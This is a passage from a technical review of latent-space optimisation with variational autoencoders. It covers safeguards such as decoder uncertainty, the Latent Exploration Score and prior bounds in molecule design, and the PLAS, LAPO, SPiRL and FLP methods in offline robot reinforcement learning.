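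Making every output valid doesn't solve the problem either. Notin and colleagues also used a junction-tree VAE, which assembles molecules from known fragments and cannot produce an invalid one. They followed the gradient of the predicted score for 100 large steps and reached an average best penalised logP of 23.7, higher than earlier methods had achieved. But only 1% of the top ten molecules passed quality filters that exclude unstable, reactive or hard-to-make compounds. Fan, Doumont and colleagues (2026) describe a similar exploit in *Search at the Cost of Sampling*, where unrestricted searches got high logP scores by moving to latents far from the centre, which decoded to long, chemically pointless chains of carbon atoms. Software that calculates logP overrates such chains, just as the soup robot's critic might overrate fast stirring.

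### Decoder uncertainty

Notin and colleagues detect bad latents by checking whether slightly different versions of the decoder agree on the output. They create these versions with dropout, which switches off a random subset of the network's units on each run. The versions should give similar predictions where the training data determined the output well, and different predictions where there were no data.

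The measure is the mutual information between the output and the decoder's weights θ:

M(z) = H(E[p(x | z, θ)]) − E[H(p(x | z, θ))].

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and the averages are over versions of the decoder. Suppose that, for the same latent, one version assigns probability 1 to molecule A and another assigns probability 1 to molecule B. Their average prediction is half A and half B, which has an entropy of ln 2, while each version alone has an entropy of zero. The mutual information is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If both versions give A and B equal chances, both terms are ln 2 and the mutual information is zero. The mutual information therefore measures disagreement between versions and excludes randomness that they all predict.

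Computing H exactly would require a sum over every possible string, up to 120 characters long. Notin and colleagues instead draw 100 strings from the decoder, compute the probability of each under 100 dropout versions of the decoder, and correct for likely strings coming up more often. A less compute-intensive estimate, which treats the characters as independent, worked for short arithmetic expressions but not for molecules.

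During Bayesian optimisation, the acquisition function proposes 20 latents at a time. The method selects the one with the best predicted score among those below an uncertainty threshold, such as the 99th percentile of uncertainty for training latents. If all 20 exceed the threshold, it selects the least uncertain. During gradient ascent, it rejects any step that would cross the threshold.

Random draws from the prior had about the same range of uncertainty as encoded training and test molecules. Draws from a Gaussian ten times as wide had much higher uncertainty, with no overlap with the other groups. By this measure, the decoder works about as well on most prior draws as on training latents, and becomes less reliable when the optimiser moves away from them. But a comparison of whole distributions could miss a few regions where the decoder works poorly, and an optimiser may find those regions.

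The threshold also needs tuning. In one experiment with the junction-tree VAE, the share of top molecules that passed the quality filters fell from 81% to 19% when the threshold was raised from the 95th percentile of the training values to their maximum.

### The Latent Exploration Score

Ronen and colleagues derive their warning signal from how sharply the decoder's output changes with the latent. If latents are draws from the prior and the decoder is a fixed, one-to-one function, the decoded outputs have a probability density of their own:

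density of the output = p(z) / √det(JᵀJ).

J is the matrix of derivatives of the decoder's outputs with respect to the latent coordinates, and the square root measures how much the decoder stretches a small region around *z*. With a single latent coordinate, a decoder that stretches an interval to ten times its length spreads the same probability over ten times the length, so the density falls to a tenth.

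Here the "output" is the decoder's table of probabilities for every character at every position, plus a normalising constant for each position, so it reflects small changes even when the most likely string stays the same. The Latent Exploration Score (LES) is the negative logarithm of the stretching factor, −½ log det(JᵀJ). Ronen and colleagues leave out the prior term p(z) because it contributed negligibly in every decoder they studied.

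They expect LES to be high near the training data, because training concentrates a good decoder's outputs there. Scores may also be high there because the decoder is confident about each character, so small movements of the latent hardly change the probability table. If so, LES would partly measure confidence. A simpler signal, the likelihood of the most probable string, picked out valid latents almost as well in about a tenth of the computing time.

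LES requires only the decoder, not the encoder or the training data, and it is differentiable. An optimiser can therefore add it to the acquisition function with a weight λ and maximise the sum, rather than discarding bad proposals afterwards. LES depends on the quality of the decoder, and Ronen and colleagues advise against using it with a poorly trained one.

### Was the prior enough?

Both groups included a safeguard based only on the prior, so their experiments test the original claim fairly directly. Notin and colleagues rejected latents whose prior density was too low. Because the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on distance from the centre, this is the same as rejecting latents beyond a maximum distance. The table gives the share of valid outputs or, for the junction-tree VAE, the share of the top ten molecules that passed the quality filters.

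| Task and search method | No bound | Prior bound | Uncertainty bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions, Bayesian optimisation | 77% | 76% | 98% |
| Arithmetic expressions, gradient ascent | 60% | 63% | 98% |
| SMILES, Bayesian optimisation, box limit 5 | 22% | 30% | 33% |
| SMILES, Bayesian optimisation, box limit 10 | 1% | 3% | 11% |
| SMILES, Bayesian optimisation, box limit 15 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
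| SMILES, gradient ascent | 4% | 57% | 22% |
| Junction-tree VAE, Bayesian optimisation | 18% | 23% | 47% |
| Junction-tree VAE, gradient ascent | 1% | 82% | 89% |

In Bayesian optimisation the prior bound did little, but this may be because it was poorly enforced. With the junction-tree VAE, nearly all the proposals exceeded the distance limit, so the method repeatedly chose the least extreme of 20 latents that were over the limit. In gradient ascent, which rejected any step over the limit, the prior bound helped a great deal with molecules. On SMILES strings, it produced a higher share of valid outputs than the uncertainty bound did.

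The drawback of the prior bound was lower scores. Among junction-tree molecules that passed the filters, the best penalised logP averaged 3.0, compared with 7.7 for the uncertainty bound. The prior bound excludes everything beyond a certain distance, including good molecules that the decoder can still produce reliably.

The arithmetic expressions are the clearest evidence against relying on the prior. Gradient ascent was limited to a permitted distance from the prior, yet only 63% of its outputs were valid, compared with 98% with the uncertainty bound. Many latents within that distance must therefore decode to invalid expressions, and an optimiser often reaches them.

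Ronen and colleagues ran 30 optimisation experiments with 22 VAEs, testing several kinds of safeguard in each experiment. Some of the VAEs use SELFIES, a notation in which every string decodes to a valid molecule, so for these VAEs the researchers count an output as valid only if it passes quality filters. The right-hand column below excludes the nine experiments on arithmetic expressions and is derived from the paper's figures for individual experiments.

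| Search method | Valid, all 30 experiments | Valid, 21 molecule experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Search within a box | 26% | 16% |
| Ten gradient steps, no penalty | 55% | 45% |
| Ten gradient steps, prior penalty | 53% | 42% |
| Ten gradient steps, likelihood penalty | 59% | 50% |
| Ten gradient steps, LES penalty | 62% | 52% |
| Gradient steps, stopped at an uncertainty limit | 64% | 49% |

The prior penalty made the outputs slightly less valid than no penalty did. It pulls latents toward the centre, where the prior's density is highest but few of its samples fall. On a larger SELFIES model with 256 dimensions, the penalty raised the share of valid outputs in two of three tasks, from 58% to 75% and from 66% to 75%, but the best scores fell from 0.49 to 0.36 and from 0.47 to 0.39. LES gave the best or nearly the best top score in 19 of the 30 experiments, compared with 10 for the prior penalty.

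How hard the optimiser searched affected the share of valid molecules more than which penalty it used. The LES penalty added 7 percentage points to that share, whereas replacing the box search with ten gradient steps added 29, probably because ten short steps cannot go far. The box had sides of length 5, which kept every coordinate within 2.5 standard deviations of the prior's mean. However, its corners were 2.5 times as far from the mean as a typical prior draw, and an optimiser that pushes many coordinates to their limits ends up near a corner.

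Ronen and colleagues also measured how well each signal ranked valid latents above invalid ones. They decoded training latents, prior draws and draws from a much wider Gaussian, then calculated the AUC for each signal. The average AUC was 0.93 for LES, 0.91 for likelihood, 0.88 for decoder uncertainty and 0.29 for prior density.

The last figure, an AUC of 0.29, is worse than chance, and reversing the ranking would give 0.71. This is surprising because the wide draws have by far the lowest prior density and should decode worst. Either many of them decoded to valid strings, or the calculation used the wrong sign for the prior. The figure is therefore weak evidence that prior density is uninformative, and the optimisation results are a better guide.

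The better signals all contain information that the prior lacks. A latent's prior density doesn't depend on training or on how good the decoder is. Decoder uncertainty and LES depend on the trained weights, and therefore on what the data covered. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato's classifier is trained directly on successful and failed decodings.

### Two objections to searching latent space

Moss, Ober and Diethe (2025), in *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS*, argue that the usual method has deeper flaws than a missing penalty. They first object to predicting scores from latents. A VAE is trained to reconstruct molecules without using their scores, so it can place molecules with very different scores close together, which makes the score hard for a Gaussian process to learn. A decoder that picks characters at random makes this worse, because one latent can then have several scores. Vu, Lähdesmäki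 and Martinelli (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Latent Space Bayesian Optimization*, likewise report that the map from latent to score differs markedly from ordinary prediction tasks. They keep the latent-space surrogate but train it further on synthetic tasks from the latent space of a molecular VAE.

They also object that a box-shaped search region cannot isolate the thin shell that holds nearly all the prior's mass. In one 128-dimensional VAE, Moss and colleagues found 95% of a sample of training codes within a shell 0.06 thick.

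An obvious response is to search only on the shell. Fan and colleagues do this by fixing every latent's distance from the centre at √d, the typical distance for a prior draw in *d* dimensions. This removed the carbon-chain exploit, which lowered the raw logP scores. The restriction did not seem to exclude many molecules, because they could find latents on the shell that decoded to 99.99% of a varied set of 20,000. They caution that although likely outputs concentrate on the shell, high-scoring ones may lie elsewhere.

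The right radius is not obvious. In *Match the Geometry Before the Surrogate*, Průšek, Novozámský and Šroubek (2026) found that the mean codes from a 256-dimensional SELFIES VAE's encoder lie about 8 from the origin, while prior draws lie near 16. This gap does not prove that there is a hole, because the encoder adds noise to each mean during training, and noise with an average variance of 0.75 per coordinate would move the latents out to 16.

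Průšek and colleagues compared a shell at the smaller radius with a box, allowing 30 evaluations per run. When the optimiser picked the best of 2,048 random candidates, the shell averaged 0.423 and the box 0.393. When it used gradient ascent on the acquisition function, the shell averaged 0.400 and the box 0.399. The shell also gave no detectable gain on a second VAE, and with random candidates it was ahead on only three of nine further tasks. These score comparisons don't show whether the shell kept the molecules closer to the training data.

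### Separating the generator from the search

COWBOYS, the method that Moss and colleagues propose, avoids both problems by using the VAE only to generate molecules. It fits the surrogate to the molecules themselves, described by counts of their chemical features, so two molecules get similar predictions when they share many features. It then draws new molecules from the VAE's own distribution, conditional on beating the best score so far. In terms of latents, it samples from

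p(z | improvement) ∝ P(f(h(z)) > best) · p(z),

where h(z) is the most likely molecule for latent *z*, and the surrogate supplies the probability of improvement. One could do this by drawing latents from the prior and keeping each with that probability, but almost all would fail once good molecules became hard to beat. Moss and colleagues instead use a random walk that repeatedly mixes the current latent with a fresh draw from the prior, in proportions that keep it on the Gaussian's shell, and favours moves that make improvement more likely.

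Here the prior limits how much probability mass the search can shift, which a bound on density does not do. A probability of improvement can't exceed 1, so if *Z* is its average over prior draws, conditioning on improvement can multiply a region's share of the samples by at most 1/*Z*. If *Z* is one in a thousand, a region with a millionth of the prior's mass can supply at most 0.1% of the samples, however much the surrogate overestimates its value, and the divergence from the prior is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. But a hole with 1% of the prior's mass could supply all the samples. The limit also assumes exact sampling, and Moss and colleagues gave up the formal guarantees of their random walk to run it in parallel.

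COWBOYS had the highest average score on 19 of 25 molecule tasks, with 300 evaluations per task. One of its clearest losses was on plain logP, where it averaged 10.7 and a latent-space search restricted to random lines reached 19.5. Carbon chains easily inflate logP, so the lower-scoring molecules may well be more realistic, but the comparison includes only scores. COWBOYS is also limited to small numbers of evaluations for now, because its exact Gaussian process becomes too slow as the number of measured molecules grows.

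## PLAS and LAPO: robot policies confined to a box in latent space

Robot engineers have no quick test for whether a decoded action is in distribution, as chemists do for whether a string is a valid molecule, so they must either compare the action with the recorded ones or trust the decoder. In PLAS (Policy in the Latent Action Space), Zhou and colleagues trust the decoder and confine the latent policy to a box around the centre of the prior.

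### How PLAS learns

PLAS begins by training a conditional VAE on the recorded actions, for 500,000 steps of 100 log entries each. The decoder then stays fixed while the policy and the critic learn by repeating these steps:

1. Take a batch of log entries. For each next state *s′*, the latent policy outputs a single latent, with no randomness. Its last layer applies tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1, and multiplies the result by 2. Every latent coordinate therefore stays within two standard deviations of the prior's mean.
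2. Decode that latent, in state *s′*, into an action *a′*.
3. Score *a′* with two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, and move both critics' estimates for the recorded action toward r + γ[λ min(Q₁, Q₂) + (1 − λ) max(Q₁, Q₂)].
4. Adjust the latent policy. The critic's gradient gives the change in the action that would raise its score, and the decoder's derivatives convert this into a change in the latent.

Two critics that start from different random weights are less likely to overrate the same action. A λ near 1 therefore guards against overestimation by giving more weight to the lower score. Zhou and colleagues used λ = 1 for most of their simulated robots and 0.75 for a real one.

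BCQ, an earlier method from Fujimoto and colleagues, draws ten latents, clips every coordinate to the range −0.5 to 0.5, makes small adjustments to the resulting actions, and picks the best one. If 1% of latents lead to a certain stirring stroke, ten draws will include that stroke only about 10% of the time, whereas a PLAS policy can choose it every time. Zhou and colleagues consider the main advantage of PLAS to be that its policy may use any action within the support, however rare it is in the logs.

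### What "in expectation" leaves open

This freedom undermines the argument for the safeguard. Under that argument, a latent with high prior probability decodes to a likely action only "in expectation", meaning on average over random draws. This does not guarantee that the single latent a policy picks will decode to a likely action.

The argument still holds for random draws restricted to the box. With 12 latent coordinates, the box holds about 57% of the prior's mass, so discarding the draws outside it can raise the share of bad actions by a factor of at most 1/0.57, or 1.75. This bound doesn't apply to a policy that picks one latent per state. PLAS lets the policy choose actions regardless of how common they are, so it loses the averaging that made bad actions rare.

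*Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) still describes PLAS and its successor LAPO as constructing a latent space "capturing the dataset support". *LASER* (2026), however, warns that a poorly learned decoder may output actions outside the support, which would defeat the purpose of the method.

### The box in twelve dimensions

PLAS largely follows BCQ's settings, in which the latent has twice as many coordinates as the action. For a simulated robot with six joints, the latent therefore has 12 coordinates. A draw from a 12-dimensional standard Gaussian is typically about √12, or 3.5, from the centre. A corner of the box, where every coordinate is 2 or −2, is 2√12, or 6.9, from the centre. About 3 in a million Gaussian draws are at least that far out.

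The table gives the same calculation for the four box limits that Zhou and colleagues tried.

| Box limit | Prior mass inside the box | Distance from centre to corner | Prior draws farther out than the corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001% | 1.7 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 1% | 3.5 | 45% |
| 2 | 57% | 6.9 | 0.0003% |
| 3 | 97% | 10.4 | fewer than 1 in 10¹⁶ |

A limit of two standard deviations is strict for a single coordinate, but the box allows all 12 coordinates to reach their limits at once, and a Gaussian draw rarely has many coordinates near their limits together. A latent with six coordinates at their limits and six at zero is farther from the origin than 98% of prior draws.

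The decoder learns almost nothing about the corners of the box. If the 50 million latents it is trained on followed the prior exactly, about 160 would be at least as far from the origin as the corners, but almost certainly none would have all 12 coordinates above 1.8 in absolute value. A latent can therefore satisfy the box limit and still lie where the prior has practically no mass, so the first step of the argument fails.

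A latent policy might go to a corner of the box, since the best point is a corner if the critic's score rises steadily along every coordinate. Reinforcement learning often produces policies that push motor commands to their extremes, which is called bang-bang control (*Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, 2021). Latents may behave differently from motor commands, though, and the PLAS and LAPO experiments don't show where in the box the chosen latents fall.

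Zhou and colleagues compared the four limits by score. A limit of 2 worked well on most of their walking and running tasks, but 0.5 was best on two of them, so they used it for those two. For their other tasks, they tried 0.5, 1 and 2 and reported the best result. They suggest that a large box allows unfamiliar actions, while a small one leaves the policy too little choice. That explanation is plausible, but they chose the limit by running the policy in a simulator, which a truly offline robot couldn't do.

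The success of the smallest box also casts some doubt on the idea that latents are safe where the prior has mass. With 12 coordinates, the box with limit 0.5 holds a hundred-thousandth of the prior's mass, and every point in it is closer to the centre than nearly all prior draws. If decoded actions are better there, it is probably because the decoder behaves well near the centre.

### Scores, a cloth and the critic's errors

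Most of the evidence for PLAS comes from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for simulated robots. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. Three of the robots walk or run. Hopper has one leg, and Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two. Each of the three has a "random" dataset from untrained policies, a "medium" one from a half-trained policy, a "medium-replay" one from everything the half-trained policy did while learning, and a "medium-expert" one that combines medium and expert data.

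The scores in the table are averages over the three robots. BEAR and BRAC are earlier methods that penalise the new policy for diverging from an estimate of the behaviour policy.

| Dataset | BCQ | BEAR | BRAC | PLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 62 | 59 | 64 | 99 |
| Medium-replay | 29 | 31 | 16 | 34 |
| Medium | 49 | 51 | 53 | 39 |
| Random | 6 | 15 | 15 | 13 |

PLAS did best on data that mixed good and poor behaviour, as one would expect of a method that can pick out rare actions. It did worst on the medium data, which came from a single mediocre policy. Its results elsewhere were uneven. It scored 123 on the largest maze for a simple rolling ball, against 41 for the next-best method, but below 1 on the largest mazes for a four-legged robot.

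Zhou and colleagues also tested a real robot arm. A clamp held one corner of a cloth, and the gripper, fitted with a touch sensor, had to slide along the edge as far as it could. At each step the robot received a reward equal to its horizontal movement, and the attempt ended if it lost the edge. The data consisted of about 7,000 steps recorded while an earlier robot was learning, plus five expert demonstrations totalling about 300 steps.

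Plain imitation failed because most of the data were poor. An ordinary, unconstrained reinforcement learning method did even worse, and BCQ did about as well as imitation. BEAR improved early in training but then declined. PLAS eventually performed about as well as the expert. This is good evidence that the method can learn from a small and mostly poor dataset, but the experiment again measured reward, which doesn't show how close the movements were to recorded ones.

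The critic's errors bear more directly on the question. If a latent policy exploits actions missing from the critic's training data, the critic's estimates should be higher than the reward the policy actually gets. Zhou and colleagues ran policies for 50 episodes on Walker2d, using the medium-expert data, and compared the critic's estimate at each step with the discounted reward that followed. BEAR's critic overestimated heavily and BRAC's underestimated heavily. The PLAS critic had consistently low error and no strong bias in either direction.

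That result makes large-scale exploitation of the critic unlikely on this dataset, but the evidence is indirect. A critic can correctly value an action that isn't in the data, especially when similar actions earn similar rewards, and a few bad states may not show up in an average over 50 episodes.

### Leaving the data on purpose

PLAS has an optional layer that adds a learned correction of at most ε to each coordinate of the decoded action. Actions range from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.2 allows a shift of up to a tenth of the full range. The scores below therefore show what happens when a policy can move away from the data, up to a known limit.

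| Largest correction (ε) | Hopper, medium | Walker2d, medium | HalfCheetah, medium | Hopper, random | Walker2d, random | HalfCheetah, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 39.3 | 10.5 | 3.1 | 25.8 |
| 0.05 | 35.5 | 64.8 | 41.3 | 11.1 | 6.8 | 25.7 |
| 0.1 | 17.5 | 66.9 | 42.2 | 11.6 | 2.4 | 27.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 62.1 | 42.2 | 12.2 | 1.3 | 27.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 39.2 | 40.4 | 13.3 | −0.3 | 28.3 |

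On Hopper's medium data, the score falls from 35.5 to 2.5 as the allowed deviation grows from 0.05 to 0.2. Fujimoto and colleagues saw a similar decline, along with less stable value estimates, when they let BCQ make larger adjustments on expert data. They attribute this to the critic overestimating the value of actions far from the data.

But the same departure can also improve scores. Increasing ε from 0 to 0.1 cuts the medium score nearly in half on Hopper but raises it by half on Walker2d. Scores alone therefore cannot show whether a policy kept to the data, which limits what can be concluded from nearly every result reported for PLAS.

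Some of the improvement may come from correcting the decoder's errors. *SPAARS* (2026) points out that a policy confined to a VAE's latent space cannot act more precisely than the decoder's reconstruction error allows. If the decoder reproduces a recorded action slightly inaccurately, a small correction could restore it and bring the policy closer to the data.

### LAPO: a decoder that favours good actions

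The PLAS decoder imitates good and bad actions alike. Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues argue in *LAPO* (2022) that this works badly when the data come from people or programs with different aims, because the useful actions may be rare. Their method keeps the latent policy and the limit of ±2 but trains the decoder to favour actions with a positive advantage, meaning the critic scores them above what the current policy would achieve in that state. The VAE's loss weights these actions by 0.9 and the others by 0.1. The decoder, critic and latent policy train in alternation, so the decoder keeps changing as the critic does.

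Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can pass an obstacle on the left for a reward of 1 or on the right for a reward of 10. Only 9% of the recorded actions lead to the high reward. Of 1,000 latents drawn from the prior, 4% decoded to high-reward actions under PLAS and 45% under LAPO. LAPO's share is close to the 47% expected from weighting the high-reward actions by 0.9 and the rest by 0.1. The PLAS latent policy always went left and averaged a reward of 1, while LAPO's averaged 10.

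So under LAPO, staying near the prior means staying near the recorded actions that the critic rates higher. The weights apply only to recorded actions, so errors in the critic can make the decoder favour a poor action but cannot directly train it to produce an action absent from the data.

LAPO had the best score on nine of 12 tasks with mixed data, and PLAS did much worse. Chen and colleagues also ran LAPO's code with equal weights for all actions, which they say makes it identical to PLAS. The average score over the 12 tasks was about 20 for the original PLAS code, 64 for LAPO's code with equal weights and 91 for LAPO itself. More than half of the improvement over PLAS therefore came from differences between the implementations other than the weighting. The exact split is uncertain because each task had only three runs and the error margins were wide.

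When Chen and colleagues removed the box limit, scores fell sharply on all four tasks they tried. They conclude that the decoder produces in-distribution actions only when its latents are close to samples from the prior. The experiment supports the need for some limit, but it doesn't show whether latents within the limit decode to in-distribution actions. Chen and colleagues decoded such latents in a separate test.

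### Two Gaussians and an empty middle

For this test, described in the appendix to *LAPO*, Chen and colleagues trained a VAE with two latent coordinates on single numbers, half drawn from a Gaussian centred at −10 and half from one centred at 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. They then decoded 5,000 latents drawn from a standard Gaussian cut off at ±2, the same limit that applies to the latent policy.

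Most outputs fell near −10 or 10, as the data do. But 19 of the 5,000, or 0.38%, fell between −5 and 5. A data point falls in that range only if it is at least five standard deviations from the centre of its cluster, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. The decoder therefore put roughly 13,000 times too much probability there. The latents that produced those 19 outputs lay along a line separating the latents that decoded to the left cluster from those that decoded to the right one.

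Zhou and colleagues had noticed a similar danger in BEAR, a rival method. They showed that when a behaviour policy has two separate clusters of actions, BEAR's measure of distance from the data can be smallest exactly halfway between them, where there are no actions. They gave this as a reason to prefer a latent space, but a decoder also has difficulty with the region between clusters.

### Why a continuous decoder fills the gap

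A neural network decoder of this kind is continuous, so a small enough change in the latent changes the output only slightly. Suppose one latent in the box decodes to −10 and another to 10. The straight line between them stays inside the box, and the output passes through every value between −10 and 10 along it, as it does along any other path between the two latents. The bad latents must therefore form an unbroken wall between the two regions. With two latent coordinates, as in Chen and colleagues' test, the wall is a thin strip. With 12, it is a thin layer around an 11-dimensional surface.

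Real actions have several coordinates, so the decoder's output can go around the midpoint between two clusters, but it must still leave one cluster before entering the other. If the recorded arm movements pass either left or right of a pot, some latents will decode to movements in between, which may go over the pot or into it. More training can't remove these latents, and neither can a perfect match between the prior and the aggregated posterior. A continuous decoder can avoid them only by dropping one of the clusters.

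It can make the wall thinner, however, by changing its output more steeply. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove how steep it has to be. Let *L* be the steepest slope of the decoder, meaning the largest change in its output per unit change in the latent. If the two clusters get equal shares of the prior's mass, their theorem implies that the share decoding to values between −5 and 5 is at least

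2Φ(5/L) − 1, or about 4/L when L is large,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw is below *x*. To put only 0.38% of draws in the middle, a decoder needs a slope of about 1,000. To match the true share of 3 in 10 million, it would need about 14 million. And to reproduce the two-Gaussian distribution exactly, including how nearly empty its midpoint is, the slope would have to be at least e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

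Salmona and colleagues trained VAEs with a one-dimensional latent on the same mixture and found that they "interpolate significantly" between the clusters. The decoders left about as little mass between the clusters as their slopes allowed, but the slopes were far too small. VAE training may discourage steep decoders, because the encoder adds noise to each latent and a steep decoder would turn that noise into large errors. Diffusion models kept the clusters apart better, probably because they apply a network many times and the slopes multiply. Later agents replace the VAE with diffusion models or flows.

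More clusters make the problem harder. For robot policies that imitate recorded movements, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, prove a trade-off between the decoder's slope and the mass it wastes:

L · B ≥ (N − 1) · (Δ/2) · φ(Φ⁻¹(τ)).

Here *B* is the share of prior draws that decode to actions outside every cluster, *N* is the number of clusters that each receive more than a share τ of the draws, Δ is the smallest gap between clusters, and φ is the density of a standard Gaussian. For a given slope, *B* has to grow with the number of clusters and the distance between them.

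Their experiments suggest that the two-Gaussian test was an easy case. They trained conditional VAEs to steer around obstacles in four simple navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 valid routes. On average, only 61% of prior draws decoded to a successful route. The rate for latents from the encoder was only slightly higher, at 65%, so most of the failures came from the third link of the argument, the decoder's output on latents like those it had trained on. Other ways of matching the latents to the prior raised the success rate for encoder latents to as much as 72%, but the rate for prior draws stayed between 57% and 64%.

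A heavier KL weight didn't solve this either. In the task with two routes, the VAE succeeded in 97% of attempts at a weight of 0.01, 17% at about 0.3 and none at 0.6 or above. At 0.6 and above, the posterior collapsed completely, so the decoder averaged the two routes and steered between them. On a real surgical robot that could grasp tissue in either of two places, a policy with no latent, trained to predict the recorded movement, also averaged the two grasps and never succeeded.

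### Does the empty middle matter?

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder can produce out-of-distribution actions. They argue that too few latents decode to such actions to have more than a minor effect, and they point to LAPO's high scores on mixed data.

The tasks offer some support for this view. Datres and colleagues estimated how many distinct clusters of actions common robot datasets contain in a given state. The average was close to one in most of the simulated datasets. Even a kitchen benchmark of the kind LAPO also uses averaged only 1.1 to 1.2. If most states have only one cluster, there is usually no gap between clusters where a policy's action could land. High scores on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how a policy behaves where the data do split into separate clusters, as they did with the surgical robot.

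The figure of 19 in 5,000 also describes random draws, and a latent policy does not draw at random. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the latent policy with random samples from the prior. Scores changed little on two walking tasks but fell greatly on two maze tasks, where useful data were scarce. On the maze tasks, the trained policy must have been choosing latents quite unlike typical random ones, as a latent policy is meant to do.

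If the critic overestimates the value of latents in the middle, where it has no recorded actions to correct it, the latent policy could choose a bad latent every time. The box limit would not prevent this. A KL penalty would discourage it, because a policy that always chose from that 0.38% of the mass would have a KL divergence of at least 5.6 nats from the prior.

The strip of bad latents in the two-Gaussian test is thin, which gives the policy some protection. If the strip is straight and passes through the centre, it is only about 0.009 wide, in a box 4 wide. The decoder's output changes so quickly there that a small step in the latent can carry the policy across the strip, so gradient training may not easily settle on it. With more clusters or a smoother decoder, the strip widens and this protection weakens.

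A tighter box would still include part of the strip. When two clusters are equally common, the boundary between them splits the prior's mass in half, so a straight boundary must pass through the centre. Reducing the limit from 2 to 0.5 would then keep the worst part of the latent space and remove much of the rest. In the two-Gaussian test, the share of bad latents among random draws from the box would rise from 0.38% to about 1%.

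The policy may also cross the wall even if the critic is accurate. A latent policy is a continuous function of the state. If it sends the arm left when the pot is on the right, and right when the pot is on the left, then at some pot position between the two, the arm must do something in between. This affects any continuous policy that outputs one action per state, with or without a latent space, and the range of such positions may be very small. But a box limit cannot prevent it, because every latent along the way is inside the box.

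One could settle whether trained policies choose these latents by recording the latents that PLAS or LAPO picks, decoding them, and measuring how far the decoded actions are from the nearest recorded actions in similar states. Zhou and colleagues measured scores and critic errors, and Chen and colleagues decoded random latents in a toy problem, but neither group made this comparison for a trained robot policy.

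## SPiRL and FLP: penalising KL divergence from a latent prior

PLAS and LAPO confine the latent to a box, and inside the box the policy may choose the same bad latent every time. A KL penalty makes that costly. The latent policy outputs a distribution over latents instead of a single one, and training maximises

E[Q(s, z)] − α KL(π(z | s) ‖ p(z | s)), with *z* drawn from π.

Here π is the latent policy, p is the latent prior and α is the weight on the penalty. SPiRL uses such a penalty to guide a robot's exploration, and FLP uses one in offline learning.

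### SPiRL: a prior over skills

Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, start from recordings of other tasks, with no rewards attached. They cut the recordings into skills, which are sequences of actions of a fixed length H. Their method, SPiRL, then works as follows:

1. Train a VAE on the skills. The encoder turns H actions into a distribution over ten latent coordinates, and the decoder turns a latent back into H actions.
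2. Train a skill prior alongside it. This network looks at the state in which a skill began and predicts a Gaussian over latents. Its loss is KL(q(z | a) ‖ p(z | s)), so it learns where the encoder puts the skills that people or programs used in that state.
3. Start the latent policy as a copy of the skill prior. The policy picks a latent, the decoder produces H actions, and the robot carries out all of them before the policy picks again.
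4. Train the policy and critic on the robot's own experience, with the KL penalty. Raise α when the divergence is above a target δ, and lower it when the divergence is below.

The target KL divergence was 1 nat for a maze and 5 nats for two robot-arm tasks. A tanh layer also kept every latent coordinate between −2 and 2, as in PLAS.

Fitting the prior to the encoder resembles the repairs to the prior in image models, but a single Gaussian can't closely match separate clusters of codes. For the two-item encoder with narrow codes at −1 and 1, the best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.005, which is almost the standard Gaussian, so the hole between the codes remains. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020) warn in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that a Gaussian prior over actions can likewise peak between two good actions. Pertsch and colleagues tried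 mixtures of Gaussians and normalizing flows as skill priors, but a plain Gaussian worked equally well on their tasks.

The maze data were 85,000 routes through small random mazes, and the test was a maze four times as large, with a reward only at the goal. For block stacking, a noisy script generated 37,000 sequences with five blocks, and the agent had to stack as many of eleven blocks as it could. The kitchen data were 400 sequences in which people steered a robot arm through tasks such as opening a microwave, and the test was a new series of four tasks.

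Only SPiRL reached the maze's goal. In the block-stacking task, it stacked an average of 3.5 blocks, compared with 1.5 for the best alternative. In the kitchen runs that Pertsch and colleagues illustrate, SPiRL finished all four tasks, an agent with a prior over single actions finished two, and an agent with the skills but no skill prior finished one.

The most informative comparison is that last agent, which had the same decoder but was rewarded for spreading its choices over the latent space instead of staying near the skill prior. It never solved the maze, rarely stacked a block, and did about as well as or worse than an agent learning from scratch. Another version started as a copy of the skill prior but trained without the penalty. It soon drifted from the prior and learned much more slowly.

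The penalty clearly helps exploration. It is harder to tell whether it keeps actions in distribution, because the experiments report rewards and the places the agent visited. Skills drawn evenly from the latent space often drove the maze agent into walls, but a collision can come from using an ordinary skill, such as moving left for a while, in the wrong place. SPiRL's decoder doesn't receive the state, because including it made learning less stable. Only the skill prior contains information about which skills suit which situations.

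Poor data also produce a poor prior. SPiRL stacked 2.0 blocks when half of the stacking data came from random actions, and 1.0 when three quarters did. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) describes several later methods that vary what the policy stays close to, including ASPiRe, which learns separate skill priors from different datasets and weights them.

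### FLP: an invertible decoder

An offline agent needs the penalty more, because new experience never corrects its critic. Xia and Sun (2026), in *Behavior Regularization with Flow Latent Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a flow-matching decoder. Following its velocity field backwards leads from an action to the one latent that produces it. Their method, FLP, goes as follows:

1. Train the flow on the recorded actions, then freeze it.
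2. Run the flow backwards to find the latent of every recorded action.
3. Train a critic on these latents, so that it scores a latent without decoding it.
4. Train the latent policy, a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation in each coordinate, to score well under the critic while paying α times its divergence from the standard Gaussian prior.
5. To act, draw four latents from the policy and decode the one with the highest critic score.

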